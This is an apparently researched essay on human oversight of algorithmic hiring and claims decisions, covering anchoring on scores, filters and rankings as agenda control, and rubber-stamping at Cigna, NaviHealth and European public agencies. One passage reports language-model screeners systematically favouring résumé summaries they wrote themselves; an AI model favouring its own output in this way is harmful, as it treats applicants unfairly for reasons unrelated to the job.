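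The follow rates rose with the tool's accuracy, as rational updating predicts. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter investigates only if the tool leaves her in enough doubt. If investigating takes effort equivalent to a fifth of the value of a correct decision, she does it when she puts the chance that the applicant is good between 20% and 80%. A more precise tool leaves fewer applicants in that range, so she investigates less. Consistent with this model, recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, but they didn't click open significantly more of the file.

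Dell'Acqua's headline claim, that recruiters with the 85% tool judged less accurately than those with the 75% tool, rests on weak evidence. The difference was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06) on a ten-point measure that combined the decision with the recruiter's confidence, and far from significant (p of about 0.5) on the interview decision itself. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the instructions also varied in tone. They said that one tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the other had performed "well" and made "some", so it is impossible to tell whether the recruiters reacted to the tone or the accuracy figure. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

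### More time to disagree

If anchoring comes from stopping too soon, people with more time should move further from a wrong answer. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 online workers who predicted whether students would pass or fail a course. The workers first practised on 15 students and learned that the AI assisting them was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students while seeing the AI's prediction, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each.

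The researchers reversed a correct prediction in eight of the 36 cases. These were medium-difficulty cases in which the participants probably knew enough to notice the mistake. They disagreed with the reversed prediction 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the prediction only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

The study was small, with two reversed cases per person at each time limit. The confidence interval for its trend runs from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to one of 27 over the extra 15 seconds. Every test case came with a prediction, so the study can't show how people would have done without one. Extra time with a student's record might improve anyone's answer, so the gain may have come from better reading as well as weaker anchoring. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under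 Time Pressure* (2023) also predicts that AI advice will anchor people more when they are hurried, and cites earlier research where time pressure strengthened other biases, including racial ones.

Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can be rational when time is scarce. In a second experiment, they gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time, but this division helped people reject wrong, low-confidence predictions, provided they could see the confidence level.

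### Do written reasons make wrong advice more persuasive?

A language model can give fluent reasons for any recommendation. These reasons might convince a manager even when the advice is bad, or they might help her spot a mistake that she could not have seen from a score alone.

The experiments are divided. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The paper also warns against reading the results as proof that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

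Rastogi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations supporting the AI's answer tended to increase over-reliance on it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found something closer to the opposite when people questioned a language model whose initial guess was sometimes wrong. In an exploratory analysis, people who also saw arguments were more accurate when the guess was wrong. But in some conversations where the person reached the right answer despite a wrong guess, the model had argued for the right answer, so people hadn't always needed to recognise a bad argument.

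More justification doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a language model or another person. The models shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often than the human advisers, but people's final donations were no different from those of participants who got no advice.

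These studies don't establish that a rationale shown beside a score will make a manager more likely to accept a mistake, but they also provide no good reason to treat the rationale as a safeguard.

### People who resist algorithms

Some people follow algorithms too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In a later paper, they found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

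People can become more resistant to an algorithm when they can see how it works. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, a fashion company, whose product allocators decide how many items to send to each store. They were given either an interpretable algorithm or an opaque one, and were more willing to accept recommendations from the opaque one. Seeing how the interpretable algorithm worked gave them reasons to overrule it. They also knew that colleagues had developed and tested the opaque one. Unlike participants in most laboratory studies, the allocators were making the kind of decision they made at work.

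Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in the public sector. They showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and a second study found the same. This is evidence against the idea that people give advice more weight because it comes from a machine. The prediction may still have influenced participants, because they could have anchored equally on both kinds of advice.

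The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow an algorithm's or expert's prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. A manager who does this may override the tool often enough to look independent, but the wrong predictions she accepts will mostly affect one group.

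When the two researchers repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence. They suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used to check childcare benefits had made officials more alert to the problem. The exploratory results from Wilson and colleagues don't fit selective adherence neatly either. Participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when severe bias matched familiar stereotypes about race and job status, but by 49.3% when it went against them. They may have resisted the stereotypical bias more because it was easier to notice.

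People can also trust advice because it agrees with what they already think. In *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predictive policing. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Officers who judge recommendations this way can reject bad ones, but they are unlikely to learn much from good ones that contradict their intuition.

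### Why the findings differ

Differences in the strength of the other evidence explain much of the disagreement. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates nearly equal, so participants had little other evidence to weigh against the recommendation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave people evidence that contradicted the prediction, and the Dutch police officers had intuitions from their work. In the formula, the same bias towards the output changes the decision in a close case but not in a clear one. A manager might therefore reject every absurd score and still let the tool's scores decide among the 20 applicants in the middle of her list.

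Whether people have seen the tool make errors also matters. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had watched the algorithm make mistakes. Rastogi and colleagues' participants had heard that the AI was 85% accurate, but only 58% of the predictions they saw in the test were correct, and nobody told them which. Many managers are in a similar position, because feedback in hiring is slow and one-sided. A manager may recognise a bad hire within a year and distrust the tool as a result, but she usually never hears again about a good applicant who was rejected, so she doesn't see that error.

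Expertise might explain some of the rest, but its effect isn't simple. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that when an AI sometimes declined to give advice, experts became more willing to accept the advice it did give, while non-experts became less willing. The paper found no sign that experts had become more confident in the AI. A hiring tool that scores every applicant never abstains, so it would not have this effect.

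Stakes probably matter too, though these experiments provide little evidence of how. An online participant loses nothing by approving the wrong imaginary applicant. A real manager has more reason to be careful, but her boss may also ask why she ignored the software. Higher stakes could therefore make managers anchor less on the score but defer to it more to avoid blame, and the log would show little change.

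### Recording a judgement before seeing the score

One remedy is to have the manager record a rating before she sees the tool's. The score can't anchor a judgement she has already made, although she may still follow it when she revises. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other designs meant to make people think before they accept advice: delaying the recommendation and showing it only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong recommendations compared with showing a recommendation and explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which suggests that managers might try to get round such a system.

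When managers must enter their own rating before they can see the score, the easiest way to get around the requirement is to enter any number. A manager can type 50 for everyone, and the record will wrongly show 150 independent judgements.

Even an honest first rating can become an anchor. A manager who has written 45 may look for reasons to stay near 45. In Rastogi and colleagues' terms, the remedy could lower b but raise c, so that she gives too much weight to her first impression instead of to the tool. The weight of advice would fall whether or not this happened, so a fall doesn't prove that the remedy has worked.

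Whether managers decide better when they record their own judgement before seeing the tool's recommendation depends partly on how often the tool is right. Suppose that doing so cuts the acceptance of wrong recommendations from 60% to 45%, and of correct ones from 90% to 85% (the figures are invented). If the tool is right 70% of the time, the manager gains 4.5 correct decisions per 100 by rejecting bad advice and loses 3.5 by rejecting good advice. If it is right 80% of the time, she gains three and loses four. The two effects cancel out at 75%. A trial of this remedy therefore needs to report how often managers accepted correct advice as well as wrong advice.

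The time needed for first ratings is easier to estimate. The recruiters who worked without a tool in Dell'Acqua's experiment took about 20 seconds per application. At that speed, rating the 150 applicants in the earlier hiring example would take 50 minutes, and rating all 600 would take three hours and 20 minutes. Spending that long on all 600 would remove much of the reason for buying a screening tool. Most real files also take longer to judge than the experiment's short form about one skill.

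An employer could instead ask the manager to rate a random sample of applicants before seeing the tool's scores. Rating 60 of the 600 would take 20 minutes, and she would need to do it before the tool removed anyone from her queue. The sample would do little to protect the other 540 from anchoring, but it would let the employer estimate how often her independent ratings agree with the tool's. The estimate would be most reliable in her first weeks with the tool.

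## How rankings and filters decide what a manager considers

A manager can protect herself from anchoring on a score by recording her own rating before she sees it, but only for the applicants who reach her. In the case of the 600 applicants, the tool removes 450 before she opens the queue, so she can't choose any of them, however carefully she reads the other 150.

Agenda control is power over which options reach the person who chooses. It determines whether a manager judges an applicant at all, while anchoring affects how she judges him. Suppose the employer hides every score and shuffles the 150 files left from the 600 applications, so that the manager has no number to anchor on and no order to follow. If her judgement is perfect, she will pick the best of the 150. But if the best of the 600 applicants was removed, she can't pick him or see from her queue that he applied.

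Some agenda control happens before screening. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters who use generative AI, divides recruitment into job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. A tool that affects sourcing can keep people from becoming one of the 600. Li, Raymond and Bergman point out in *Hiring as Exploration* (2025) that job platforms such as LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter use machine learning to choose which applicants to recommend, so an employer can depend on an algorithm it did not choose to buy.

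### What survives the cut

Suppose first that the tool's order has nothing to do with the manager's taste. Each applicant, including her favourite, then has a 25% chance (150 in 600) of staying in the queue. The chance that the tool removes all of her top five is about 0.75⁵, or 24%, so there is a 76% chance that at least one of them stays. On average, the best of the remaining 150 would be her fourth choice out of the 600.

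A random filter might therefore do the manager little harm if her fourth choice is nearly as good as her first, but it harms the favourite much more, because he loses his chance of the job three times out of four for no reason.

Shorter lists are far worse for both of them. Cleo Valeroso, an executive at AI Squared, a company that helps organisations adopt AI, describes tools whose top ten becomes the shortlist without anyone asking how the tool produced it (WorkLife's *Most managers use AI for their top personnel decisions*). This is only one person's account. If a tool picked ten of the 600 at random, the manager's favourite would be on the list less than 2% of the time, and the best of the ten would on average be her 55th choice.

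A useful tool should rank people somewhat as the manager would. The table shows how much this agreement helps when the tool keeps 150 people, assuming that her ratings and the tool's both follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0 means the two sets of ratings are unrelated, and 1 means they put everyone in the same order.

| Correlation | Favourite survives | At least one of top five survives | All of top five survive |
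|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 76% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 98% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 84% | over 99% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 98% | over 99% | 77% |

Even a modest correlation between the tool's scores and the manager's makes her favourite much more likely to get through the filter, because he is so far above average on her scale. But a correlation describes all 600 applicants together and can hide a consistent mistake about a few of them. Suppose the tool matches the manager's taste closely, except that it gives a very low score to anyone with a career break, and 30 of the 600 have had one. The correlation could still be high, but if her favourite is one of the 30, he has almost no chance of getting through.

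An override rate calculated on the 150 files the manager sees can't show whether the filter removed good candidates. She would see the same files and make the same decisions whether the 30 people with career breaks were all unsuitable or included the five she would have ranked highest.

The rate can also understate how good a filter is. If the tool's and the manager's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 across all 600 applicants, the correlation drops to about 0.27 among the 150 the tool keeps, because the filter has already removed most of the people both would have rated low. An auditor who saw only the queue might conclude that the two sets of ratings were barely related, even though this filter keeps the manager's favourite 84% of the time.

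### Take it or leave it

The manager with 150 files still has plenty of choice, but some tools offer her a single proposal, such as a price, which she can only approve or refuse. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed how this affects a decision, using the example of local referendums on public spending. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level, usually set by law. Romer and Rosenthal called the official the agenda setter and assumed that he wants the largest budget he can get.

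The same reasoning applies to a manager who approves prices. Suppose that the price stays where it is if she refuses a proposed rise. She would ideally like a rise of 3%, and she dislikes a price that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. A 6% rise would be as far from her ideal as no rise, so she prefers anything in between to refusing. If head office wants the highest price and has configured the tool accordingly, the tool can propose 5.9% and she will sign, without having been misled or having made an error of judgement. She would also have signed a proposal of 3%.

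With these preferences, the highest rise she will accept is twice her ideal, minus the fallback. A worse fallback therefore lets the setter get a larger rise. If the price would fall by 2% when she refused, perhaps because a temporary surcharge was about to expire, she would accept almost 8%. If the contract already guaranteed a 2% rise, she would accept no more than 4%, and if it guaranteed 3% or more, the setter could get nothing above the guarantee. The limits also depend on how much she dislikes overshooting her ideal. If each point above it bothered her twice as much as each point below it, she would refuse anything over 4.5% when the fallback was 0%.

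A hiring manager who rejects everyone on a shortlist is often left with an empty post. If two of her staff are on leave, she may accept a candidate she would normally turn down. Whoever controls the shortlist therefore has more freedom in choosing whom to put on it when she urgently needs someone.

Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing their model on school budgets in Oregon, where each district's fallback depended on a spending base from 1916. They predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a low base would approve larger budgets. If proposals had to compete, the fallback should make no difference. In 1978 they were still developing the test.

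The model depends on "barriers to entry", meaning that nobody else can propose an alternative. If the manager can change 5.9% to 3% herself, or ask for a comparison of several prices, she can get what she wants. The setter also has to know her limit, because a proposal of 6.5% would fail and leave the price unchanged. Rosenthal (2012) himself wrote in a later chapter, *The Setter Model*, that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

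A partial barrier can also affect what the manager signs. Suppose the software lets her edit a price, but only if she writes a justification and waits for a second approval. If she dislikes that as much as a price one point from her ideal, she will sign anything up to 4%. A company that wants to know whether its managers can really amend proposals should check how long an amendment takes, as well as whether the system has an edit button.

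A committee may not gain by asking the same setter to try again. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who can make a series of proposals, adapting each to the results of earlier votes. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many settings, she always gets her favourite outcome, whatever the original fallback was and even though the voters look ahead. This result applies to groups, where different majorities can pass different proposals. A lone manager is safer because she can refuse any change she doesn't prefer.

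### Position in a list

A ranking doesn't remove anyone, but it has much the same effect as a filter if the manager stops reading at the 40th file. The effect of an option's position is hard to measure because the options at the top of a list are often the best ones and people might have chosen them anyway, so researchers need lists in random order.

*The Power of Rankings* used such lists from a field experiment at Expedia, the travel site. A hotel's position affected whether people looked at it, but not whether they booked it once they had looked. In a dissertation on the same experiment, Ursu concluded that rankings save people search effort without changing what they expect from a hotel or how much they value it. This is close to pure agenda control, since the order affected which hotels people considered but not how they judged them. Hiring may differ, because a manager who believes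 that a tool has assessed the applicants has more reason to infer something about them from their order.

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, studied a task closer to hiring. They showed 1,079 online participants lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs, and asked them to choose four in order of preference. Some participants saw the original lists, each with seven men and three women. The rest saw the same lists with the genders swapped, and the figures below exclude them. Participants who saw the original lists got either the site's own order, a random order or a "fair" order, which moved women up so that their share near the top was closer to their 42% share of workers on the site.

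After the researchers accounted for each worker's displayed record, a drop of about three places roughly halved the odds of being a participant's first choice and cut the odds of being among the four by about a fifth. The next table shows how often the first choice was a woman.

| Job | Site's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
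| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

The order mattered less for the four choices taken together. In moving assistance, women's share of all four rose from 23.3% under the site's order to 28.5% under the fair one. Order therefore matters more to an employer with one vacancy than to an employer with four. Fair ranking also had less effect where the men had completed far more jobs than the women, which suggests that participants read the records rather than just picking whoever came first.

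Sühr and colleagues chose lists in which most of the women were near the bottom, so these gaps don't describe TaskRabbit as a whole. The experiment also can't separate agenda control from other kinds of influence. All ten workers fitted on one screen, and the researchers told participants that the ranking algorithm had analysed full résumés that they couldn't see. Participants may have looked at everyone and then sensibly given some weight to the order. Position probably affects attention more on a list of 150, which takes an hour or more to read.

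People who read every file can be hard to sway. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US college, admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. Their decisions were largely the same whichever model's score they saw. If the college had used one of the models to filter the applications before anyone read them, the choice of model could have determined which applicants the officers considered.

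### Language models as screeners

The order of résumés can affect the screening tool as well as the manager. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs. They made stronger and weaker versions of each résumé by adding or removing specific qualifications, so they knew which version a model should pick. When shown two résumés at a time, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time if it came first. With four résumés, the strongest did best when it came last.

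The direction of the effect varies. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) used lists of 15 candidates and found that one model did well when the right résumé came first. Much of that advantage seemed to come from the first résumé always being labeled "A". An employer can't correct for such effects without testing its own setup, and its applicants can't know what position or label they received.

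Scoring each résumé separately avoids the problem of order, but someone then has to choose a threshold. Roy and colleagues found that the threshold that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no recommendations was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If an employer switched from the first model to the second and kept its threshold at 60, the threshold would go from stricter than the model's own recommendations to more lenient, without anybody deciding to change the standard. The recommendations could also be too coarse to be useful. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still recommended shortlisting him every time.

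Models are generally better at recognising a clear difference in quality than at recognising that there isn't one. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs. Larger and newer models tended to do better. But the models did not reliably decline to choose between equally qualified candidates. Many real systems don't allow a model to decline. For example, a filter that must keep exactly 150 people has to separate the 150th from the 151st even if they are equally qualified.

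Something irrelevant to the job may determine which applicants a manager considers. In a simulation in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), language models chose four finalists from ten résumés. Five candidate profiles each appeared twice, once with a summary written by a person and once with a summary written by the model doing the choosing. The models systematically favoured their own summaries. An applicant might therefore be shortlisted because he happened to use the same model as the employer.

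Two filters can also show similar totals in a monthly report while passing different people. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared screening by a single call to a model with an exchange between two AI agents, one acting for the candidate and one for the employer. The two procedures passed similar numbers of applications, but not the same ones, and some applications that passed only one procedure did not pass again on a rerun. The paper doesn't show which procedure chose better people, but it does show that an employer needs to compare filters applicant by applicant and run each one more than once.

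### Filters that never see their mistakes

Hiring models are usually trained on data about people the firm has interviewed or hired. If a model rejects everyone with an unusual background, the firm never learns how those applicants would have done, so it has no evidence for changing the next version of the model.

Li and colleagues studied this problem using 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large US company. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé stage. The researchers compared the recruiters' choices with those of two algorithms. The first was a standard model that picked the applicants it rated most likely to be hired if interviewed. The second added a bonus for uncertainty, so it sometimes picked applicants because the firm knew little about people like them.

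Suppose one applicant has an estimated 12% chance of being hired, with an optimistic estimate of 14%, and another has an estimated 10% chance, with an optimistic estimate of 18% (the figures are invented). The standard model would recommend interviewing the first, and the exploring model would recommend the second. If the second applicant does badly, the firm has lost an interview slot. Whatever the result, the firm learns something about similar applicants that it would not have learned by rejecting him.

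| | Interviewees eventually hired | Black or Hispanic interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms did much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but they would have sent very different people to the hiring managers. A manager who saw only the standard model's list might have been pleased with the candidates without knowing that the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees had more than halved.

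The figures for the algorithms are estimates, because many of the applicants they preferred were never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred how these applicants would have done from similar ones who were interviewed. That is reasonable here, since the recruiters never met the applicants and had largely the same information as the algorithms. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so Li and colleagues could compare strict recruiters with lenient ones. The strict recruiters' picks did no better, which suggests that the recruiters weren't spotting talent that the data missed. However, "quality" in this study mostly means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted, and there was little information about how people performed afterwards.

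### People filter too

An obvious objection is that somebody has to shorten the list, and that people do it badly. The recruiters at the company in Li and colleagues' paper are a good example. A study of software hiring cited in the paper found that recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. Reading 600 résumés at that speed takes five hours and ten minutes, compared with 50 hours at five minutes each.

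One junior engineering job in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) drew 34,493 applications. Reading them all at 31 seconds each would take almost 300 hours, and the paper describes some rough filtering as unavoidable. Recruiters in the control group had a résumé score based on keyword matching, and they may well have used it as a shortcut.

The researchers then tested whether a better source of information improved the shortlist. An AI system interviewed applicants, and chance determined whether recruiters saw its reports. In the first of two experiments, 46% of the candidates shortlisted with the reports passed a final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without them. The manager conducting the interview didn't know which group a candidate came from. The second experiment, on the 34,493 applications, found a similar gap,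 but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1, the company whose system they tested.

The AI interview was also a filter. It took 30 to 40 minutes, and about 75% of the people invited never completed it. Aka and colleagues think this reflects motivation more than ability. They also cite an experiment by other researchers in which an AI-evaluated interview put off the most qualified applicants and women in particular. No recruiter rejected these people, so a count of rejections would leave them out.

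Rules written by people can screen out candidates as crudely as software does. In a Harvard Business School and Accenture study cited by Chief Talent Officer, 88% of employers said their hiring process screened out qualified high-skilled candidates because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description. People probably wrote most of those criteria, and software may only have applied them.

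A tool should be judged against the screening it would replace, not against a manager who reads every application, but software and recruiters still filter differently. Recruiters may be careless in different ways, so an applicant who fails with one may succeed with another. A single model can apply the same mistake to every vacancy, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found that employers who shared one vendor's algorithm rejected the same people more often than independent decisions would predict. A manager can also ask a recruiter why an applicant isn't on the list, but she can check this with software only if it lets her search the people it removed.

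The test suggested earlier, returning 30 of the 450 removed applicants to the queue unmarked, can help compare the two, but one vacancy isn't enough. If the manager interviewed none of the 30, the 450 could still include up to about 40 people she would have wanted to see. If she and her colleagues interviewed none of 300 applicants returned over ten similar vacancies, that plausible maximum would fall to about four per vacancy. Repeating the test with files that recruiters had rejected would show whether the software was losing more good applicants than the recruiters were.

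## Rubber-stamping: what records of sign-off show

A filter can keep a case from reaching the manager, but she may also sign the cases that do reach her without judging them. Rubber-stamping means signing off without an assessment that could have led to refusal. An override rate near zero doesn't prove it, because the manager may have read every file and agreed.

### Two approvers who never refuse

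Suppose two finance directors each sign 400 purchase orders a year and have never refused one. The first sees the orders only after the goods arrive, when the company already owes the money, so her staff buy what they like. The second signs before anyone buys anything. Her staff know she would refuse first-class travel, so they don't ask for it. Both directors have an override rate of zero, but only the second influences what the company buys.

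One way to tell them apart is to imagine a change in the director's standards. If the second director started to allow first-class travel, staff would soon request it, whereas the first director's staff would carry on as before. This is the counterfactual test for material influence again, except that it varies the approver's standards instead of the tool's output.

The second director doesn't have to read every order to keep this control. Let p be the chance that she reads an order properly, G what an employee gains from a bad order that gets through, and L what he loses if she catches it. He has no reason to submit a bad order if

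pL > (1 − p)G, or equivalently p > G/(G + L)

If he would lose nine times as much by getting caught as he would gain by getting away with it, she needs to read only slightly more than one order in ten. She rubber-stamps the rest, since she signs them without assessing them, but she still has real authority over all 400. The definition therefore applies to individual signatures, and an approver who rubber-stamps most orders may still be in control.

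A model is harder to discipline in this way. Refusing its recommendation has no consequences for it, and it will usually produce the same output for the same case until somebody changes it. A data team can retrain it on a manager's refusals, but only on those in the record. The second director's staff can guess what she would refuse without ever seeing her refuse anything, but a model trained on her record, which contains only approvals, would treat every recommendation as acceptable.

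A contract can also penalise the vendor when managers reverse its outputs, though the managers who sign off on those outputs may have no say in the contract. Its terms can even reward the wrong recommendations. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, describe how the US company NaviHealth offered to manage patients' care after they left hospital and share any savings with the patients' insurers. Such an arrangement gives the vendor a reason to recommend less care, whatever an individual reviewer thinks of the recommendation.

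### Job centres in Poland

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. *Poland*, by the Berlin research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reports that job-centre clerks collected 24 pieces of data about each person, eight at registration and the rest in a computer-based interview. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each answer to an option on a list. The list for the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined the profile.

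The clerk could then accept or refuse the result. Early statistics suggest that clerks refused just under one in 100 results. AlgorithmWatch says that they mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. About 30% of people were in the third profile, for which job centres offered little in practice, so a wrong result could deprive someone of most of the available help.

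Clerks accepted the system's output 99% of the time, but in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their day-to-day work and 80% said the system should change. An accurate system could still be useless if its scores only confirmed what clerks already knew. Even so, these opinions make it less likely that clerks accepted the scores because they trusted them.

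The rate may also miss some of the clerks' influence. Practice varied between offices, and some staff adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have picked a different answer from the list before the system calculated the score, and the log would have shown an acceptance.

In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court found a breach of the constitution because the government rather than parliament had decided what data the tool could use. The ruling did not depend on whether clerks had exercised any judgement. The government then moved to abolish the tool by December 2019.

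### Prisons in Catalonia

RisCanvi estimates the risk that a prisoner in Catalonia will reoffend, harm himself, be violent in prison or break the terms of temporary leave. Staff use it when they consider leave, transfers and parole. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 750 people, including psychologists and social workers, work with it daily. They interview inmates every six months and enter the results, and a statistical model rates the risk as low, medium or high. About 100 of the staff are validators, who see the rating before they decide whether it fits the data their colleagues entered.

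Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, gave AlgorithmWatch his own estimate that validators' decisions match the RisCanvi algorithm's result in at least 95% of cases. The article doesn't report how long validators spend on a case. The Eticas Foundation, which has examined the system, writes that staff mostly seem to accept the result by default, though they may often agree with it. Castillo, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, finds that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If he is right, accepting its result without review may sometimes benefit the inmate.

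Validators make so few changes that they can't correct many mistakes. An official report from 2014 found that the tool had rated 77% of reoffenders as medium or high risk, along with 43% of the people who didn't reoffend. A later analysis of the same data found that 82% of predictions of reoffending were wrong. Together these figures imply that about 109 in 1,000 inmates would reoffend, and that the tool would rate 84 of them and 383 others as medium or high risk. If validators changed 50 of the 1,000 ratings, and each change lowered the rating of one of those 383 people, 333 ratings would still be too high in hindsight. This is only an illustration, because the department has since adjusted the tool to reduce false alarms.

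The match rate also leaves out decisions that staff made without a current assessment. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. Staff had either never done one or let it expire after six months.

### Cigna's batches of denials

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the time doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, spent rejecting claims. Cigna's PXDX system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, checks claims against a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each diagnosis and flags claims that don't match. Medical directors, who are doctors employed by Cigna, then reject the flagged claims in batches with an electronic signature. Former employees said the directors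 saw no patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her more than 10,000 hours.

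ProPublica could not establish how often doctors approved a flagged claim, so nobody can calculate an override rate from its report. But the time per case is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than an override rate would be, because the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short to assess a medical record. They may have read some claims more closely, but even if they spent 0.2 seconds on nine claims out of ten, they would have had only about ten seconds for each of the others.

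The system's creator, Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, defended it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny. However, the list could be wrong about a particular patient, so a doctor still had reason to read the claim. Cigna refused to pay $350 for one man's vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary. ProPublica doesn't show how common such errors were.

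Appeals gave Cigna little financial reason to avoid denials. It expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. Even if every appeal succeeded, the formula for the finance director implies that losing one would have to cost Cigna 19 times what an unchallenged denial saved before the denials stopped saving money overall. An insurer that loses an appeal over a bill usually has to pay the bill and the cost of handling the appeal, which together come to much less.

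Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. Members of its health plans are suing in federal court in California, and on October 30, 2026 they asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Their claim that Cigna used the tool unlawfully is still an allegation.

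### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth decided how long to keep paying for patients in nursing homes under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with 6 million others in its database and estimates the length of stay, sometimes to a tenth of a day.

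Ross and Herman report that the case managers who knew the patients did not sign the decisions. These case managers, typically therapists or nurses, talked to the patients, collected their records, ran the algorithm and recommended either more care or a denial. A physician then made the final decision. When employees complained in 2021 that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations for more care, a supervisor told them that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." NaviHealth said it was unaware of such complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

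According to internal documents, case managers had to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the algorithm's prediction in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. One case manager had 27 patients, and up to 40 in a recent week. If the algorithm predicted 17 days for each of 27 patients, the 1% target would allow fewer than five extra days for the whole group. Ross and Herman also report that one patient needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the predicted stay, more than three times that allowance.

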